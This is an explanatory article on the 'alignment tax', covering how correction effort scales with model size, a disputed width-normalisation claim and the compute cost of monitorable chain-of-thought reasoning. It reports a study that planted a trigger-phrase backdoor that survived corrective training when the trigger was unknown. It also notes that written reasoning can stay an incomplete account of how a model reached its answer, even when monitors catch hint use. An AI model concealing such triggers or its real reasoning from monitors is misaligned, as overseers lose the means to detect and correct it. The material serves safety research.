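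The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions are averages over a range of model sizes, and the trend seems to get steeper as models grow. For dispositions, leaving out the models with fewer than 3 billion parameters raises the exponent from 0.48 to 0.71. Canale estimates the exponents at 72 billion parameters as 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, though with wide margins of error. Low exponents for small models therefore do not guarantee that correction will take a shrinking share of the budget for large ones.

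Canale shows that this kind of steepening occurs whenever a burden is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose that, for a model of size $N$, one kind of failure takes $100N^{0.5}$ units of work to correct and another takes $N^{1.2}$. The faster-growing part is about 1% of the total at $N = 1$, but becomes the larger part once the model is more than about 720 times as large.

The result for false answers also depends on the target. Before any correction, the largest model gave false answers 12% of the time, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the fixed target when the runs are read in a comparable way. The advantage of large models on false answers therefore comes mostly from starting closer to the target.

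These studies do not measure the alignment tax itself. Canale counted a correction in the Qwen models as successful only if the MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its original value, and so measured how much training was needed with the tax held under that limit. The smallest Qwen model met the targets for false answers and dispositions in only one of six runs, because it lost too much general knowledge. A very small model may therefore be unable to learn much new behaviour without losing something else, which fits the early finding that the alignment tax was larger for small models.

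How much a developer knows about a fault can matter more than the model's size. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models, making them answer a trigger phrase with an insult. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The burden does not include the work of finding faults, so the total work of making a large model safe could grow faster than these exponents suggest.

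The paper is a single-author preprint and makes no claim about how the most advanced models behave. In the spam experiments, smaller models went through more rounds of training than larger ones, which may have made the exponent too low.

### A claim about the width of models

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, uses "alignment tax" to mean something different, a negative correlation between reasoning and truthfulness across models. Among eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, those that scored higher on a reasoning test scored lower on a truthfulness test (correlation −0.989). In many other families, the relationship is negative for small models and positive for large ones. When Amin divides all scores by the model's width, the number of values each layer passes on, the Pythia correlation becomes +0.963. Amin concludes that the tax results from a narrow output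 and that wider models can reduce or avoid it.

The division can produce a positive correlation by itself, as Amin acknowledges. In the following invented example, truthfulness falls steadily as reasoning improves.

| Width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 50 | 39 | 12.5 | 9.75 |

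Dividing the scores changes their correlation from −1 to +0.99, although the models are the same. Both columns now fall mainly because the width rises.

The explanation could still be right, since Amin also supports it with a separate measurement of the output layer, but the change of sign is very weak evidence for it. The models are also base models, which have had no alignment training, so their scores can show how two abilities vary from model to model but not how much a particular model loses when its developers align it.

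### Paying for readable reasoning

Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The *monitorability* of this reasoning is how well a reader can tell from it what influenced the answer. Guan and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning tends to be more monitorable. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer and performs equally well. OpenAI has called the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax".

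Generating one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens needs about 140 trillion operations. A model with 10 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens needs about 200 trillion, which is 43% more. If the smaller model can match the larger one with only 5,000 tokens, it needs 100 trillion, so there is no alignment tax. Unlike a longer training run, extra computation at this stage recurs with every answer, so it matters more for a developer who competes with others over a long period.

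Some improvements in monitorability need no such replacement. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters through 800 steps of ordinary training with rewards for correct answers. At intervals, they gave the models questions with a planted hint and had another language model, the monitor, judge from the written reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. They scored monitorability as the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, so a monitor that flags every answer scores zero.

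| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The models' reasoning became more readable, mostly in the early steps of training, even though nothing in the training rewarded readability. The early gains are somewhat overstated, because each uses the best score reached during the first 300 steps. The gains also depended on the data. Training only on science data made the larger model's reasoning harder to monitor on programming questions. Training only on instruction data improved monitorability but not overall performance, while training on a mixture of all the data types improved both.

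Looking for the cause, Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the models' responses became more predictable and as the models paid more attention to the question. The answers did not become more dependent on the written reasoning, so a monitor may get better at detecting that a hint was used while the reasoning remains an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Allowing the models to write more during training sometimes improved their performance but limited the gain in monitorability.

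These results come from following the same small model over time, rather than comparing a small model with a larger one, so they do not refute the monitorability tax. They suggest developers could lower the tax by choosing better training data. Some of the tax may be unavoidable, though. If a model can work out an answer without writing down the steps, making it write them for a reader takes extra computation, however good its training was.
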